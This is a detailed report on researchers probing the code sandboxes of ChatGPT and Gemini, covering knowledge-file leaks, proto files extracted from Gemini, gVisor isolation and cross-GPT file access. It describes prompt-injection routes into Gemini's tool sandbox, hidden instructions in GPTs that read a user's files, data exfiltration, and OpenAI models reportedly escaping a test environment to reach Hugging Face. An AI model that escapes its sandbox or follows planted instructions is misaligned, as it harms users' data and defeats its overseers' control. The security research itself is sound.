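Figueroa told Dark Reading that the behaviour was "a pure design flaw" and that OpenAI hadn't documented it. He worried that people had put their organisations' confidential information into custom GPTs without realising that others could access it. He also thought that what ChatGPT revealed about its sandbox might one day help someone escape from it.

OpenAI pointed to its documentation, which told builders not to include information they didn't want users to know, and to a warning on the page for uploading knowledge files. That warning said that conversations might include the files' contents and added, "Files can be downloaded when Code Interpreter is enabled." The Decoder had seen the upload page's warning by 14 November 2023, exactly a year before Figueroa's post.

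The warning is a good answer to the charge that OpenAI hadn't documented the downloads, since it was accurate and builders saw it when they were about to upload a file. But OpenAI also blocked the most direct way of downloading a file, which is hard to reconcile with its position that all of this was expected. The block could mislead a careful builder, who might test a GPT from a second account, ask for a file, get "File not found" and reasonably conclude that the file was safe.

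Some builders expected more privacy than they had. The six who told their GPTs to keep files secret had left Code Interpreter on, although turning it off would have stopped the downloads more reliably. In July 2026, the builder of a commercial GPT asked in the OpenAI forum thread *Is it expected that users can open Knowledge Base JSON files* whether users could open files containing proprietary data. The reply was to treat everything a custom GPT can access as public. The warnings hadn't ended the confusion, though one thread can't show how common it is.

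In his post, Figueroa sides with OpenAI. One section explains why these behaviours "Aren't Bugs They Are Features", and he praises the openness of custom GPTs as a way to build trust. He warns that people may be unknowingly exposing sensitive information, but concludes that the sandbox is not a security flaw. On Hacker News, however, he repeated that he considered it a design flaw.

The difference may be related to the conditions under which he published. 0DIN says in the same post that it releases details of a vulnerability only with the AI company's written consent. Figueroa said on Hacker News that the post went as far as the lawyers would allow, and that a planned second part had been cancelled. This could explain the friendly tone, though he didn't say OpenAI had asked for it.

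He also hinted that he had found more than he could publish. Others can't evaluate findings he didn't describe, so they don't strengthen the case against OpenAI. According to BleepingComputer, legal limits kept him from uploading malicious scripts that might have tried to escape the sandbox. His experiments stayed inside it, and he never seriously tested whether code could get out.

### Willison's proposal

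Willison commented in the Hacker News discussion that little in the post looked like a vulnerability to him. The exception was the problem with knowledge files, which he had seen people complain about before. He was a little surprised that OpenAI hadn't dealt with it.

He didn't want to keep all knowledge files out of the sandbox, because some custom GPTs need them there. One of his own GPTs ran JavaScript with a copy of Deno that he had uploaded as a knowledge file, so Code Interpreter needed access to that file. But a GPT that answers questions about a company handbook doesn't need the original PDF in the sandbox, because ChatGPT can split the handbook into passages and give the model the relevant ones.

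The existing Code Interpreter switch applied to the whole GPT, so a builder had to give up calculations to protect a file. Willison suggested letting builders choose, for each uploaded file, whether ChatGPT could search it, open it in Code Interpreter, or both. The owner of the handbook could then leave Code Interpreter on for calculations without making the PDF downloadable.

Willison's proposal would not have helped Levels.fyi, whose GPT needed the spreadsheet in the sandbox to draw its charts. The forum reply from 2026 suggests a better solution for such cases, keeping the data on the builder's own server and having the GPT request only the results it needs. The proposal also would not have stopped the search tool from sending whole documents to the browser, which OpenAI would have had to fix separately.

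OpenAI does not appear to have adopted the idea. Its 2026 guide for builders, *Creating and editing GPTs*, lists Code Interpreter as a capability of the whole GPT and describes no setting for individual files. According to OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT*, the company plans to retire most custom GPTs on 11 December 2026 and move their builders to plugins, which can also include reference files.

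## What did researchers find in the sandbox of Bard and Gemini?

Google's sandbox was much emptier than OpenAI's. Johann Rehberger looked through it in late 2023 and early 2024, while the chatbot was still called Bard, and found nothing sensitive. In August 2024 two bug bounty hunters, Roni Carta and Justin Gardner, copied the main program from a preview of Gemini's sandbox. The program contained confidential definitions that Google had included by mistake.

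### What Rehberger saw in Bard

Rehberger first had trouble seeing the output of his Python code, because Bard often left printed results out of its replies. Bard did show charts, so he had the code draw its output as text on an empty chart, which gave him the file names as a picture. His January 2024 post on Embrace The Red also describes an easier method. When he asked in English for the contents of a folder and told Bard to plot the names as a graph, Bard ran the necessary code fairly reliably. He thought this was probably because drawing charts was one of the feature's main uses.

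Rehberger found few files to list. The /etc folder, which holds Linux's settings, had four files, while an ordinary installation has dozens. Under /usr he found a program named entry_point in /usr/bin/entry, a single font (Google's own), and a folder named "grte", which Carta later expanded as Google Runtime Environment. That folder held basic system libraries, one of which had "borg" in its name, after the system that runs Google's own services.

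The temporary files included a folder called "google3", Google's name for its internal code repository. Rehberger's listing shows that folder holding only fonts, settings and similar files for Matplotlib, a charting library that anyone can download.

He found no data from earlier sessions, so Google didn't seem to reuse a sandbox for a second conversation. Nothing he saw was sensitive or gave access to other users' data, though he said there was still a lot to explore. He found the sandbox less capable than ChatGPT's, where he had managed to install the programming language Go. He guessed that Google had built Bard's mainly for calculations and charts.

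Bard often changed Rehberger's code, so a folder that looked empty might not have been listed properly. His list of programs and libraries is more trustworthy because Carta and Gardner's work supports it. The program they copied out in August 2024 came from the same location, and it specified a library file that it needed to start. Rehberger's listing shows that file in the same subfolder of "grte". Bard is unlikely to have guessed such an unusual location.

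### An invitation from Google

Rehberger worked as an ordinary user, but Carta and Gardner had Google's help. Google invites small groups of outsiders to look for flaws in its AI products at events called bugSWAT, and Carta and Gardner took part in 2023. *We Hacked Google A.I. for $50,000* (Carta, 2024) describes a hotel suite in Las Vegas where Google's engineers sat with the hackers, answered questions and checked the source code to say whether an idea was worth pursuing.

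One question that year led an engineer to discover that colleagues had written a secret signing key, an ordinary sentence, directly into the code. The engineers doubted that an outsider could have guessed it. They debated in front of the hackers whether the find deserved a reward, and Google paid $1,000.

Carta and Gardner returned to Las Vegas in the summer of 2024. The dates on the files they extracted show that they were working on 7 August. They discussed winning the event's Most Valuable Hacker award in Critical Thinking - Bug Bounty Podcast's *Episode 84* (2024), released on 15 August. Carta's technical account, *We hacked Google’s A.I Gemini and leaked its source code* (2025), followed on 27 March. Carta writes that Google gave them early access to the next version of Gemini and detailed documentation of its new features.

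In this preview, a user could click a button to run a Python program that Gemini had written, or replace it with another program first. Gemini couldn't rewrite the code before it ran, so Carta and Gardner, unlike Rehberger, didn't have to wonder whether the chatbot had run what they asked for.

The researchers decided not to attempt a sandbox escape. gVisor and several other layers of defence protected the sandbox, and they knew of nobody who had got through. Google offered $100,000 for an escape, but the researchers wanted a different kind of challenge. A member of Google's security team had suggested looking inside the sandbox for data that wasn't supposed to be accessible there.

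### Copying out the program

The sandbox could run only one program, a version of Python that Google had compiled itself, so Carta and Gardner had no ordinary command line. But this Python included the standard library for working with files, which they used to list the folders under /usr with the size and permissions of each file. In /usr/bin/entry, where Rehberger had seen entry_point, they found a 579 MB program of the same name.

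Getting the file out of the sandbox kept the researchers up past three in the morning. Every kind of internet connection they tried failed, so they printed the file as text instead. Printing it all at once froze the sandbox until it timed out. They then printed about 10 MB at a time, using a tool to repeat the request for each of the nearly 60 pieces, and joined the pieces on their own computer.

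Standard analysis tools recognised the result as a Linux program and unpacked a tree of folders from it. The program is almost certainly real, because a language model could hardly have invented 579 MB of data that unpacks correctly.

### Source code that Google had already approved

One of the unpacked folders was called google3, like the one Rehberger had seen, but this one contained Python source code written at Google. Carta and Gardner thought they had found something the company never meant to release, and one file seemed to confirm it. It contained a random-looking string, with a comment that the string was there to detect attempts to dump the script. Presumably, software outside the sandbox could check a program's output for the string to detect when someone was printing the code.

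Google's security team had reviewed this code and approved it for public exposure well before launch. The string was left over from an earlier effort to prevent unintended printing, and Google apparently saw no reason to remove it. Like the rules that GPT-4 recited to Jurkovich, this restriction looked serious from inside the sandbox but mattered little to the company that had put it there.

In Carta's listing, the folder specific to Google's chatbot is named "lamda", after one of the company's earlier language models, and contains 20 files. Six are standard files that mark a folder as a Python package. Judging by their names, most of the others run the user's Python, format error messages, prepare charts for display or pass messages to tools. Other folders hold general-purpose code for tasks such as networking and testing, as well as libraries from outside Google.

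Nothing in these listings appears to be part of the language model or its training software. The code does a similar job to the application Stanley had read in ChatGPT's sandbox two months earlier.

### How a sandbox with no network reached Google Flights

The failed connections had shown Carta and Gardner that the sandbox couldn't reach any network, but Gemini could still use Python code running there to look up flights and get data from other Google services. The approved source code showed how this worked.

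A running program identifies each file or connection it has open by a number called a file descriptor. When one program starts another, it can pass along a connection it has already opened, so the new program can exchange messages through it even if it isn't allowed to open connections itself. In Google's sandbox, code wrote a request to one descriptor and read the answer from another. A program outside the sandbox received the request and communicated with Google's services.

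Each request named a tool, an operation and the details that the operation needed. Carta gives the example of a user who asks for the earliest flight from Toronto to New York, and reconstructs the process roughly like this:

1. Gemini plans to find all the flights between the two cities over the next week, sort them by date and take the first.
2. It writes Python code for this plan, using the tools available to it.
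3. The system starts a sandbox with access to Google Flights.
4. The code sends its request through the channel, receives the flights and sorts them.
5. Gemini uses the output to write its reply.

Google used a similar design years before Gemini in App Engine, a service that runs customers' web applications in sandboxes. According to Security Explorations' *Google Vulnerability Research Grant* (2018), a study that Google funded, Java programs there had two such channels on descriptors 3 and 4, one mainly for files and the other for Google's services. A comment in Gemini's code lists 3 and 4 as an older default, although Carta and Gardner found 5 and 7 in use. The match may be a coincidence, because Linux programs normally reserve 0, 1 and 2 for basic input and output, so 3 and 4 are the next available.

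### Why some sandboxes had tools and others didn't

Once Carta and Gardner understood the message format, they could write their own requests and call Google's tools directly. But they noticed that some sandboxes had tools that others lacked, depending on how the sandbox had started.

When a user clicked the button to run code, the sandbox had the descriptors for the tools, but nothing outside was listening to them. When Gemini started the sandbox to carry out its own plan, the program outside listened and responded. This division is sensible because Gemini needs Google Flights to answer a question about flights, while someone testing a sorting program doesn't.

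Carta and Gardner wondered whether they could get their own code into a sandbox with access to tools. Google's team had shown them a research paper on ReAct, a method in which a language model alternates between reasoning about a problem and taking actions, using the result of each action in its next step. Such a model in effect generates its own instructions, so if an outsider could insert text into the planning stage, Gemini might follow it and run the outsider's code with access to tools.

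They tested the idea with Google's security team. It occasionally worked, and their code then ran in what appeared to be a sandbox with access to the tools. The outcome varied because a language model's output is partly random. Carta doesn't give a success rate.

Reaching such a sandbox left Google's other safeguards in place. Carta acknowledges that Google treats all code in the sandbox as untrusted, keeps its safety checks outside and filters every tool call. Carta still saw some advantages for an attacker. Code repeats an action more reliably than a request in English does, and combining several tools is easier with code. An attacker might also be able to manipulate a tool's results. Carta presents these as ideas for further work, and the post doesn't describe a successful attack that used them.

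### The suspected route to Google's internal files

Carta and Gardner had found a message handler, the part of a program that responds to one kind of request, that looked as if it might read files on Google's internal systems. If code in a sandbox with tools could send it a message, they would have a way to read data outside the sandbox. That would have been a much more serious problem, and they hoped it would qualify as a P0, Google's label for its most urgent problems.

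They couldn't test this properly because they only sometimes reached a sandbox with tools. Google's security team investigated for them and found that the handler wasn't available through the sandbox's message channel. Carta says it could only be called externally, but doesn't make clear from where.

The definition of a message shows an outsider what a request should look like, but a program at the other end still has to accept it. The evidence on whether it does is Google's own review, as reported by Carta. Outsiders can't repeat that review, but Google's engineers could see both ends of the channel and were running an event to find such flaws.

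### The proto files

Carta and Gardner made more progress when they returned to the program they had copied. Google's programs exchange messages in a compact format called Protocol Buffers, and a proto file defines how these messages are structured.

For example, a request for flights might contain little more than the number 1 followed by "YYZ" and the number 2 followed by "JFK". The proto file defines field 1 as the departure airport and field 2 as the destination. Without the file, a reader has to work out what each field means, which is much harder when the message is long and full of unfamiliar codes.

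The day after copying the program, the pair extracted all the readable text from it and searched for "Dogfood", Google's term for testing its unreleased products internally. The search turned up parts of internal proto files. The same text also contained classification.proto, which describes how Google classifies data. According to Carta, these definitions covered Google's internal categories for user data but didn't include any user data. Carta withheld the search results for legal reasons, so readers can't judge how revealing they were.

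A search for proto files related to security produced the names of at least 16 more. Six were in a folder for credentials, which a person or program presents to prove its identity. Five others belonged to LOAS, the system that Google's programs use to authenticate themselves to one another. Such files describe the structure of a credential but don't contain working passwords or keys, so nobody could log in with them.

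Carta reports checking that the program contained the data for one of these files, authenticator.proto. The post gives only the names of the other 15, which is weaker evidence because one proto file can refer to another by name without including its contents.

### How the files got past the review

Google's security team had reviewed the sandbox's contents and cleared them for disclosure. The security proto files were included by mistake. When Google turns source code into a finished program, an automated step adds these files if it detects that the program might need them to enforce Google's internal rules. It added them to the sandbox program, which didn't need them.

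Checking the finished program after this step could have caught the problem. Google had decided to expose only the Python code, but the proto files ended up in the same 579 MB file.

Carta writes that the definitions had ended up "in the wild", although the pair found them in a preview that Google had opened to them before release. It is unclear whether ordinary users could have copied the same files. Rehberger's listing shows that the public version of Bard already had a program with the same name in the same folder in January 2024, but he doesn't report copying it, and Google may have built that version without the extra files.

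Carta credits the finding with winning the Most Valuable Hacker award but mentions no payment for it. The post about the 2023 event listed individual sums, including a $5,000 bonus for the event's "coolest bug". Google may still have paid for the proto files, and the award alone doesn't show how serious the company considered the leak.

### What a leaked definition is worth

Google had dealt with similar leaks before. *Google App Engine for Java*, by the Polish security company Security Explorations, includes a record of the company's correspondence with Google about flaws it had found in App Engine. In March 2015, the company reported that the service was exposing internal data, including a configuration file for Google's account system. Google replied that the file contained nothing secret or sensitive but shouldn't have been there. It also promised to review what else the service's program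 files exposed.

Security Explorations still found proto files in the 2018 study, and counted 1,032 definitions in a single App Engine file, nearly twice as many as in 2014. A newer version of the service exposed far fewer, so Google evidently didn't need to include so many to run it.

The company conceded that the file's contents might have no immediate use, but still considered the exposure risky because attackers could learn about Google's services and how they authenticate users. If the attackers later broke into Google's network some other way, this knowledge could help them find what they wanted and communicate with it.

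A later case shows that proto files can be useful in practice. Brutecat's *StubZero* reports that in December 2025 a Google web service was giving out the definition of any message in the company's code repository, which the researcher called "a gold mine" for an outsider. The service was also leaking internal records, which brutecat decoded using the definitions. Google gave the report its highest priority within hours, but the report covered both leaks, so the rating is weak evidence of how much the definitions alone mattered.

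Even a complete set of definitions doesn't let an outsider use Google's internal services. As brutecat understands the system, each service lists which callers may make each kind of request. Carta and Gardner had run into a similar limit when they found a promising handler that the sandbox couldn't reach. Their proto files might at most have helped someone who already had another way in.

### Was it really Gemini's source code?

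In the title of the 2025 post, Carta claims that the pair hacked Gemini and leaked its source code, then adds "(at least some part)". The Python files were source code, and Google had written some of them for Gemini, but it had also approved their exposure, as Carta explains. People who read that Gemini's source code has leaked will probably think of the language model, but the files listed in the post relate to running Python and calling tools.

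The proto files were confidential, and they count as source code in a broad sense because programmers write them. But they define the structure of messages, not how programs process them. The title is therefore accurate only if "source code" includes both the approved Python and these definitions, and it exaggerates what Google lost.

"Hacked" also overstates what Carta and Gardner did, since they ran code where Google allowed users to run it and read a file that the sandbox allowed them to read. The harder part was extracting such a large file and working out which of its contents mattered. They first suspected that the Python code was sensitive, but it turned out to be harmless. They reported the proto files because they knew Google treats such definitions as highly confidential.

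In a Hacker News discussion of the post, a Google engineer who works on the system explained how the sandboxes start. Critics pointed out that proto files similar to the leaked ones were already available online.

One public collection, *Google App Engine*, contains the definitions that Ezequiel Pereira, a student from Uruguay, extracted from that service in 2018. This suggests that Carta and Gardner were not the first outsiders to see this kind of material. Their files may still have contained something new, because Pereira's copies were about six years old by then and Google can add fields to a definition without changing the file's name.

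The leak could still do harm despite the critics' point, because a definition can remain useful long after it becomes public. In January 2026, brutecat and another researcher were still consulting Pereira's collection when they found a way to send requests to Google's internal services.

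## What do the findings show about how the sandboxes are isolated?

Researchers inferred how the sandboxes are isolated mostly from effects they saw inside them, such as a failed connection or an odd version number. Their inferences range from guesses to near certainties, and OpenAI and Google have confirmed only some of them.

### The kernel from January 2016

One of Jurkovich's readers noticed in 2023 that ChatGPT's sandbox seemed to run a Linux kernel from January 2016. OpenAI's bug bounty rules, as Willison quotes them, include the full identification line that the system prints on request, which lists the kernel as Linux 4.4.0 and the build time as Sunday 10 January 2016, 15:06:54 Pacific time.

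gVisor answers a sandboxed program's kernel requests itself, including the request for the kernel's name and version, so the 2016 version reported inside the sandbox doesn't show which kernel the server runs. A server still running a 2016 Linux kernel without later fixes would be an easy target for hostile code, because researchers have published many flaws in the kernel since then.

Debian's *linux64.go*, a gVisor source file from December 2022, contains that answer as fixed text. Its release number and date match OpenAI's line to the second. In a comment beside them, gVisor's developers explain that they chose version 4.4 as a stable, long-supported Linux to imitate, and set the build time five minutes after its release. *Linux 4.4* (Torvalds, 2016), the release record, gives the time as 15:01:32 on the same Sunday, five minutes and 22 seconds before that build time.

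It is far more likely that gVisor was printing its fixed text than that someone built a kernel at that exact second and OpenAI was still using it seven years later. A later change in gVisor's *version* (2026) supports this. The developers had raised the release number to "4.19.0-gvisor" but left the date alone, even though Linux 4.19 didn't come out until 2018 and so can't have been built in January 2016.

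Other people have also misread the kernel version that gVisor reports. In *Update kernel version reported by uname -r*, thundergolfer (2024) asked gVisor's developers to raise the number after a user took it to mean a very old Linux kernel was running. Someone else in the discussion blamed the version number for a program that kept freezing. A developer replied that "gVisor isn't Linux" and that a higher number wouldn't change how gVisor behaved.

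*Tearing into ChatGPT's container environment* (pncnmnp, 2026) gives more direct evidence. When asked to print the sandbox's start-up log, ChatGPT returned one whose first line was "Starting gVisor...". Most of the other lines were jokes, such as "Searching for needles in stacks...". A real kernel's log describes the machine it runs on, so gVisor returns a dummy log for security reasons.

gVisor's *Docker Quick Start* recommends this log as a way to check that gVisor is running, but warns that an attacker could easily copy it. ChatGPT could also have learned the jokes from that page. However, the processor details that pncnmnp obtained match gVisor's code as well. The code always gives the processor's model name as "unknown" and its cache, a small store of fast memory, as 8,192 KB. The developers say in a comment that they made that size up. Both values appeared in the sandbox, and OpenAI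 has no obvious reason to fake them.

OpenAI's rules confirm what the version line appears to show, though the quoted passage doesn't name gVisor. An outsider can't tell from that line how old the real kernel underneath is, or whether OpenAI keeps gVisor up to date. So the 2016 date doesn't show whether OpenAI had patched the machine.

### The container and the user account

The process list in *Secrets of the ChatGPT Linux system* contains only a handful of programs, with numbers starting at 1. A cloud server would normally run many more. Abhishek Bhardwaj, who works on the systems that run untrusted code at OpenAI, explains in *From fork() to Fleet* (2026) how ordinary containers produce this effect. Linux gives each container its own view of processes, folders and network connections, so a program can be number 1 inside the container and have a different number on the host. Under gVisor,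 the Sentry keeps a separate process table instead, but a user sees much the same list.

Linux has a second mechanism that limits each container's processor time and memory, because a program with a private view could still use up the host's resources. These limits probably explain why Willison found 56 processors but only about 4 GB of memory in ChatGPT's sandbox in 2026, an odd combination for a computer meant for one user. A commenter whom pncnmnp took to be a former OpenAI employee said that the containers shared the processors, which would mean that each user could see all 56 but didn't have them to themselves.

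The settings provide more evidence of a container. Leerink found a setting with the address of the sandbox's software image, which OpenAI kept in a Microsoft service for storing container images. OpenAI's developer documentation also uses the word "container", so the use of a container is not in doubt.

The user account is a weaker barrier. In 2024 every program Stanley listed ran under the account "sandbox", so the account didn't separate the user's code from OpenAI's internal application. Under OpenAI's rules, a user inside the sandbox should see no other account. By the end of 2025, some programs belonged to root, the administrator account.

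In a January 2026 session published in *ChatGPT Containers can now run bash, pip/npm install packages, and download files* (Willison, 2026), ChatGPT created a folder with a shell command. The listing shows root as the folder's owner, which suggests that ChatGPT was running shell commands as the administrator, at least in that session.

Root access would be serious on an ordinary Linux machine. Bhardwaj warns that root can read private keys and almost anything else, and that code which takes over the kernel can also read other programs' memory. In a gVisor sandbox, root has administrator rights only over an imitation of Linux. It can change files there, including OpenAI's, but its requests still go to the Sentry.

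### Network and storage

OpenAI has confirmed the block on outgoing connections that Jurkovich and Stanley ran into. In January 2026, Willison found a setting in the sandbox that read "caas_packages_only", which fits the exception for software packages that he had observed.

Willison also examined the tool that downloads files from public addresses. When he had it fetch a file from a server that kept logs, the request came from an address in Microsoft's cloud and listed ChatGPT as the sender. Code in the sandbox couldn't make requests to public addresses, so a program outside the sandbox probably made this one.

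Such a tool could leak data through the web addresses it requests. Instructions hidden in a document might lead ChatGPT to request an address containing a user's private information, which the website's owner would then find in the server's log. Willison tried to make ChatGPT download from an address it had assembled itself. The tool blocked the download because the address hadn't appeared earlier in the conversation. He thought the protection was sound, but wondered whether an experienced security researcher could get around it.

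A failed web request shows only that one route is closed. Another may be open, as a later leak through name lookups demonstrated.

The storage findings are easier to interpret because OpenAI explained one of them. Jurkovich had found that files could pass between conversations. In the comments on *Jailbreaking GPT-4's code interpreter*, McMillan replied that OpenAI provided no more than one sandbox per user. Two conversations belonging to the same person therefore used the same sandbox, and the isolation was between users. A year later, Stanley could no longer reproduce the overlap, so OpenAI had apparently begun to isolate each user's conversations from one another. Neither Jurkovich nor Stanley could have told from a file alone whether the conversations shared a whole sandbox or only a disk.

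A restart undid Stanley's changes to the system, so OpenAI must keep an original copy that users can't alter, but he couldn't see how it did this.

### How Gemini's sandbox starts

Google's design is clearer because the engineer who joined the Hacker News discussion of Carta's post described it. The engineer confirmed that the sandbox used gVisor and said it also relied on saved checkpoints and a copy-on-write file system.

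A checkpoint is a saved copy of a running program's state that a new sandbox can resume from. Bhardwaj says restoring saved memory this way can start a sandbox in milliseconds. A copy-on-write file system lets many sandboxes share one set of files, and makes a private copy only of the parts each sandbox changes.

Suppose a file has three blocks, A, B and C, and a user's program overwrites B. The system stores the new block for that user alone and keeps the original. Another user's sandbox still reads the original B, and both sandboxes share one copy each of A and C. Google can delete the changed block when the first user's session ends.

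This fits Rehberger's observation that Bard's sandbox held no data from earlier sessions. But he couldn't have identified the mechanism from that, since a system that made a full copy for every user would have given the same result. The method also requires Google to save the checkpoint before any user's data enters the program's memory. Otherwise, every sandbox started from that checkpoint would receive the data.

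### Two ways to build a sandbox

OpenAI gave ChatGPT a general-purpose Linux computer, while Google built a narrow environment around one program. The table compares what investigators found between 2023 and mid-2026. The Gemini column includes findings from the preview that Carta and Gardner tested.

| | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel | gVisor, inferred from its version line, start-up log and processor details | gVisor, confirmed by a Google engineer |
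| Software inside | A general Linux system with many programs and a web application | A custom Python program, system libraries and little else |
| Commands | Python and shell commands | Python only |
| Network | No direct outgoing connections; software packages through OpenAI's servers in early 2026 | No outgoing connections |
| Storage | An uploads folder; changes to the system disappear on restart | Shared original files with private changes |
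| Channel to the assistant | OpenAI's servers connect to the web application | Code sends tool requests to a program outside, which filters them |
| What a visitor can find | The application's source code, settings, running programs and users' files | A 579 MB program containing approved source code and confidential proto files |

Users can explore more in ChatGPT's sandbox, but most of what they find is publicly available software. OpenAI added the web application and a few settings, such as the addresses of its internal package servers. The files that most need protection are those that users upload and those that builders attach to custom GPTs.

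Gemini's sandbox contained very few files, but its one large program held the confidential proto files. Keeping the sandbox small gave Google fewer files to check, though it still had to check what was in them.

The channels also carry different risks. OpenAI's servers start every exchange with ChatGPT's sandbox, so the main risk to them is bad responses. In Gemini's sandbox, untrusted code can request a live Google service, so Google's program outside the sandbox must filter those requests correctly. Outsiders could test only some of that filtering.

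### The model as a possible attacker

The early arguments were mostly about what a curious or hostile user might do. Bhardwaj also considers what the model itself might do. He gave his talk on 1 July 2026, according to the technology news site The Stack.

He doesn't expect the model to write malicious code, but says it might become "overzealous" and try to gain administrator rights or exploit a kernel flaw to finish its task. On a cloud server, it could then reach the data in other users' sandboxes on the same machine. During training, a model might attack OpenAI's own systems or copy out its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves.

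Bhardwaj compares several ways of running code by how easily an attacker could reach the host's kernel. The operator of an ordinary container can block some kinds of requests to the kernel, but can't predict which ones an AI agent will need, so strict rules may break legitimate work.

Bhardwaj agrees with gVisor's developers that needing two separate flaws makes an escape harder. But he points out that models are getting better at finding and combining flaws.

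He therefore prefers microVMs, which are virtual machines that each have their own kernel. The processor keeps this kernel separate from the host's, so a program that takes over the virtual machine's kernel controls only that machine. "Micro" refers to the small program that manages the machine, and the system inside can be a full version of Linux.

An attacker could still escape a microVM through a flaw in the virtualisation software or in the simulated disk and network devices. Bhardwaj says this has happened before and expects it to happen again. MicroVMs also lose time when switching between guest and host, and make it harder to share memory and graphics processors. He accepts these drawbacks because engineers can often compensate for slow software, while a company may not regain its users' trust after a breach.

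The Stack reported that OpenAI used microVMs. This may be true of some of its systems, but pncnmnp had found gVisor's start-up log in ChatGPT only weeks before the talk. The two accounts may not conflict, because OpenAI could also run gVisor inside a virtual machine.

Later in July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had deliberately let the models use an internal server for software packages, and they reached the internet by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in it. According to The Stack, they didn't need to defeat the kind of isolation Bhardwaj had described.

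ChatGPT's sandbox also had an exception for package servers in January, though the incident doesn't show that those servers had the same flaw. Such exceptions matter as much as the isolation itself, because a separate kernel can't protect a server that code in the sandbox is allowed to contact.

By the end of August, package installation no longer worked in ordinary ChatGPT, according to news.baeke.info's (2026) summary of Willison's later tests. OpenAI may have removed it because of the incident or for an unrelated reason. The code environment in ChatGPT Work, a product for paying subscribers, had real internet access. Findings about the network in one OpenAI product therefore may not hold for another.

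### What an investigator can't see from inside

The type of processor is also uncertain. Some of the processor details gVisor shows are made up, but others come from an instruction that identifies the processor. In pncnmnp's first test, the details from that instruction indicated an Intel design from 2014. A few hours later they indicated one from 2019, which suggests that OpenAI was using more than one kind of machine.

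The same data indicated that gVisor was running on top of a hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines. A hypervisor can change the information that programs get about the processor, so pncnmnp couldn't be sure that the real processor was made by Intel. The presence of a hypervisor also doesn't show whether each user had a separate microVM or many users shared one large virtual machine. The 56 processors and the comment about sharing them make a shared machine more likely, but they don't prove it.

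A user also cannot tell how many other people are using the same machine. Jurkovich never noticed anyone else, but good isolation would hide other users even if there were many.

Monitoring, including the outside controls McMillan mentioned, is just as hard to judge. After the Hugging Face incident, Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, told The Stack that nobody appeared to have monitored the test environment beyond recording the models' output. He based this on what OpenAI had disclosed, and OpenAI didn't answer The Stack's questions about monitoring.

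The researchers' failure to find an escape is weak evidence that none exists, especially since few of them seriously tried. Figueroa, Carta and Gardner chose not to try. Google's $100,000 reward is better evidence than any one researcher's investigation because it gave skilled people a reason to look, but Carta said only that he knew of nobody who had succeeded.

An escape from a different Google sandbox, one for JavaScript, began with an error message. PentesterLab (2026), a security training company, describes a researcher who tried two ways of reaching forbidden functions from the sandbox. Both failed, but the second error message contained the name of the component that Google had written to check permissions. The researcher then had something specific to study, and eventually achieved a complete escape into Borg, the system that runs Google's services.

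## When did a look inside reveal a real failure of isolation?

Two flaws in ChatGPT's sandbox could have given one person access to another's data without a sandbox escape. The first let a custom GPT read and change files from its user's other conversations, and OpenAI fixed it in May 2024. The second let data leave the sandbox through the system that looks up internet addresses, and OpenAI finished fixing it in February 2026.

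### One sandbox for all of a user's conversations

The first flaw began as an oddity that Jurkovich noticed in 2023, when a file saved in one conversation turned up in another. A reader of *Jailbreaking GPT-4's code interpreter* objected that people would expect OpenAI to keep conversations separate. McMillan called the overlap "a bit of an implementation detail". He explained that conversations open at the same time shared a disk, but the rest of each running session stayed separate. He agreed that this was "a bit surprising (though it has no security impact)" and said OpenAI was discussing ways to make it more intuitive.

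Some readers shared his view. One pointed out that each user had a separate, short-lived machine, and that two conversations overlapped only if they took place close together. Another worried that even if the overlap was only between the same user's conversations, software outside the sandbox might have been built on the assumption that they were separate.

McMillan's answer was reasonable as long as the same person gave the instructions in both conversations, since users learn nothing new by opening their own spreadsheet from a second conversation. But "no security impact" was slightly too strong even in mid-2023. If an attacker had got a victim to upload a document with hidden instructions, those instructions could in principle have made ChatGPT read files left over from an earlier conversation.

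### A personal finance file and a stranger's GPT

Custom GPTs gave strangers a much easier way to supply instructions. When OpenAI launched them on 6 November 2023, it promised in *Introducing GPTs* (2023) that builders would not see users' chats with their GPTs and that users would decide whether a GPT could send data to an outside service. However, a GPT with Code Interpreter turned on ran its code in the same sandbox as everything else its user was doing.

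Johann Rehberger, who also explored Bard's sandbox, described the consequences in *Lack of Isolation between Code Interpreter sessions of GPTs*, published on Embrace The Red in early 2024. One of his examples was a file of personal finances. An attack on its owner could have gone like this:

1. A user uploads a table of bank transactions to ChatGPT and asks for a summary of the month's spending. ChatGPT puts the file in /mnt/data.
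2. Soon afterwards, the user opens a GPT that a stranger has built for planning holidays, with Code Interpreter turned on.
3. The GPT runs some code, and that code runs in the sandbox where the bank file is still stored.
4. Following the stranger's instructions, the GPT looks through /mnt/data and reads the bank file or overwrites it.

The user never gave the file to the holiday GPT and might not remember that it was still there.

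With only a few requests in plain English, Rehberger created a file in an ordinary ChatGPT conversation, then opened a custom GPT and asked it to list the same folder. The GPT could see and overwrite the file. He also found the same hostname, the name assigned to a computer, in both conversations. Jurkovich's file could have travelled through a shared disk, but the matching hostname in Rehberger's test suggests that both conversations were using the same container.

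GPT builders were at risk too. As soon as a private GPT ran code, ChatGPT copied its knowledge files into the shared sandbox, where the user's other GPTs could read them without any request from the user. Figueroa later wrote about people who downloaded the files of a GPT themselves while using it.

Rehberger showed that a stranger's GPT could read the file, but not that the stranger could get its contents out of the sandbox, which had no internet access. There were other ways to get data out at around that time. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's Python code writer has a major security hole* reports that attackers could steal data from files in the sandbox if a user pasted a malicious web link into ChatGPT. Rehberger also found this flaw, and Avram Piltch of the technology site Tom's Hardware confirmed it. So Rehberger was probably right that a malicious builder could steal files, though he didn't show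 the two steps working together.

A GPT could overwrite a file without getting any data out of the sandbox. If a holiday-planning GPT had changed a few amounts in the bank file, ChatGPT's next summary could have been wrong, and few people would have suspected that GPT.

Users could do little about this. The sandbox reset itself after a period without use, but Rehberger couldn't tell how long that period was, and a command that had once seemed to force a reset no longer worked. He advised people to delete sensitive files after using them and to be careful with other people's GPTs.

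### Six months from report to fix

Rehberger reported the flaw to OpenAI in early November 2023, within days of the launch. OpenAI confirmed that it was a security problem but didn't answer his later questions about its status. He waited more than 90 days before publishing his findings, as security researchers usually do when a company hasn't fixed a flaw. OpenAI fixed it in May 2024.

In November, Rehberger had recommended that OpenAI give every GPT session its own container and scan GPTs for hidden or malicious instructions. The one change he had noticed by the time he published was that new GPTs had Code Interpreter turned off by default. This protected builders who didn't need the feature but did little against a malicious builder, who could turn it on.

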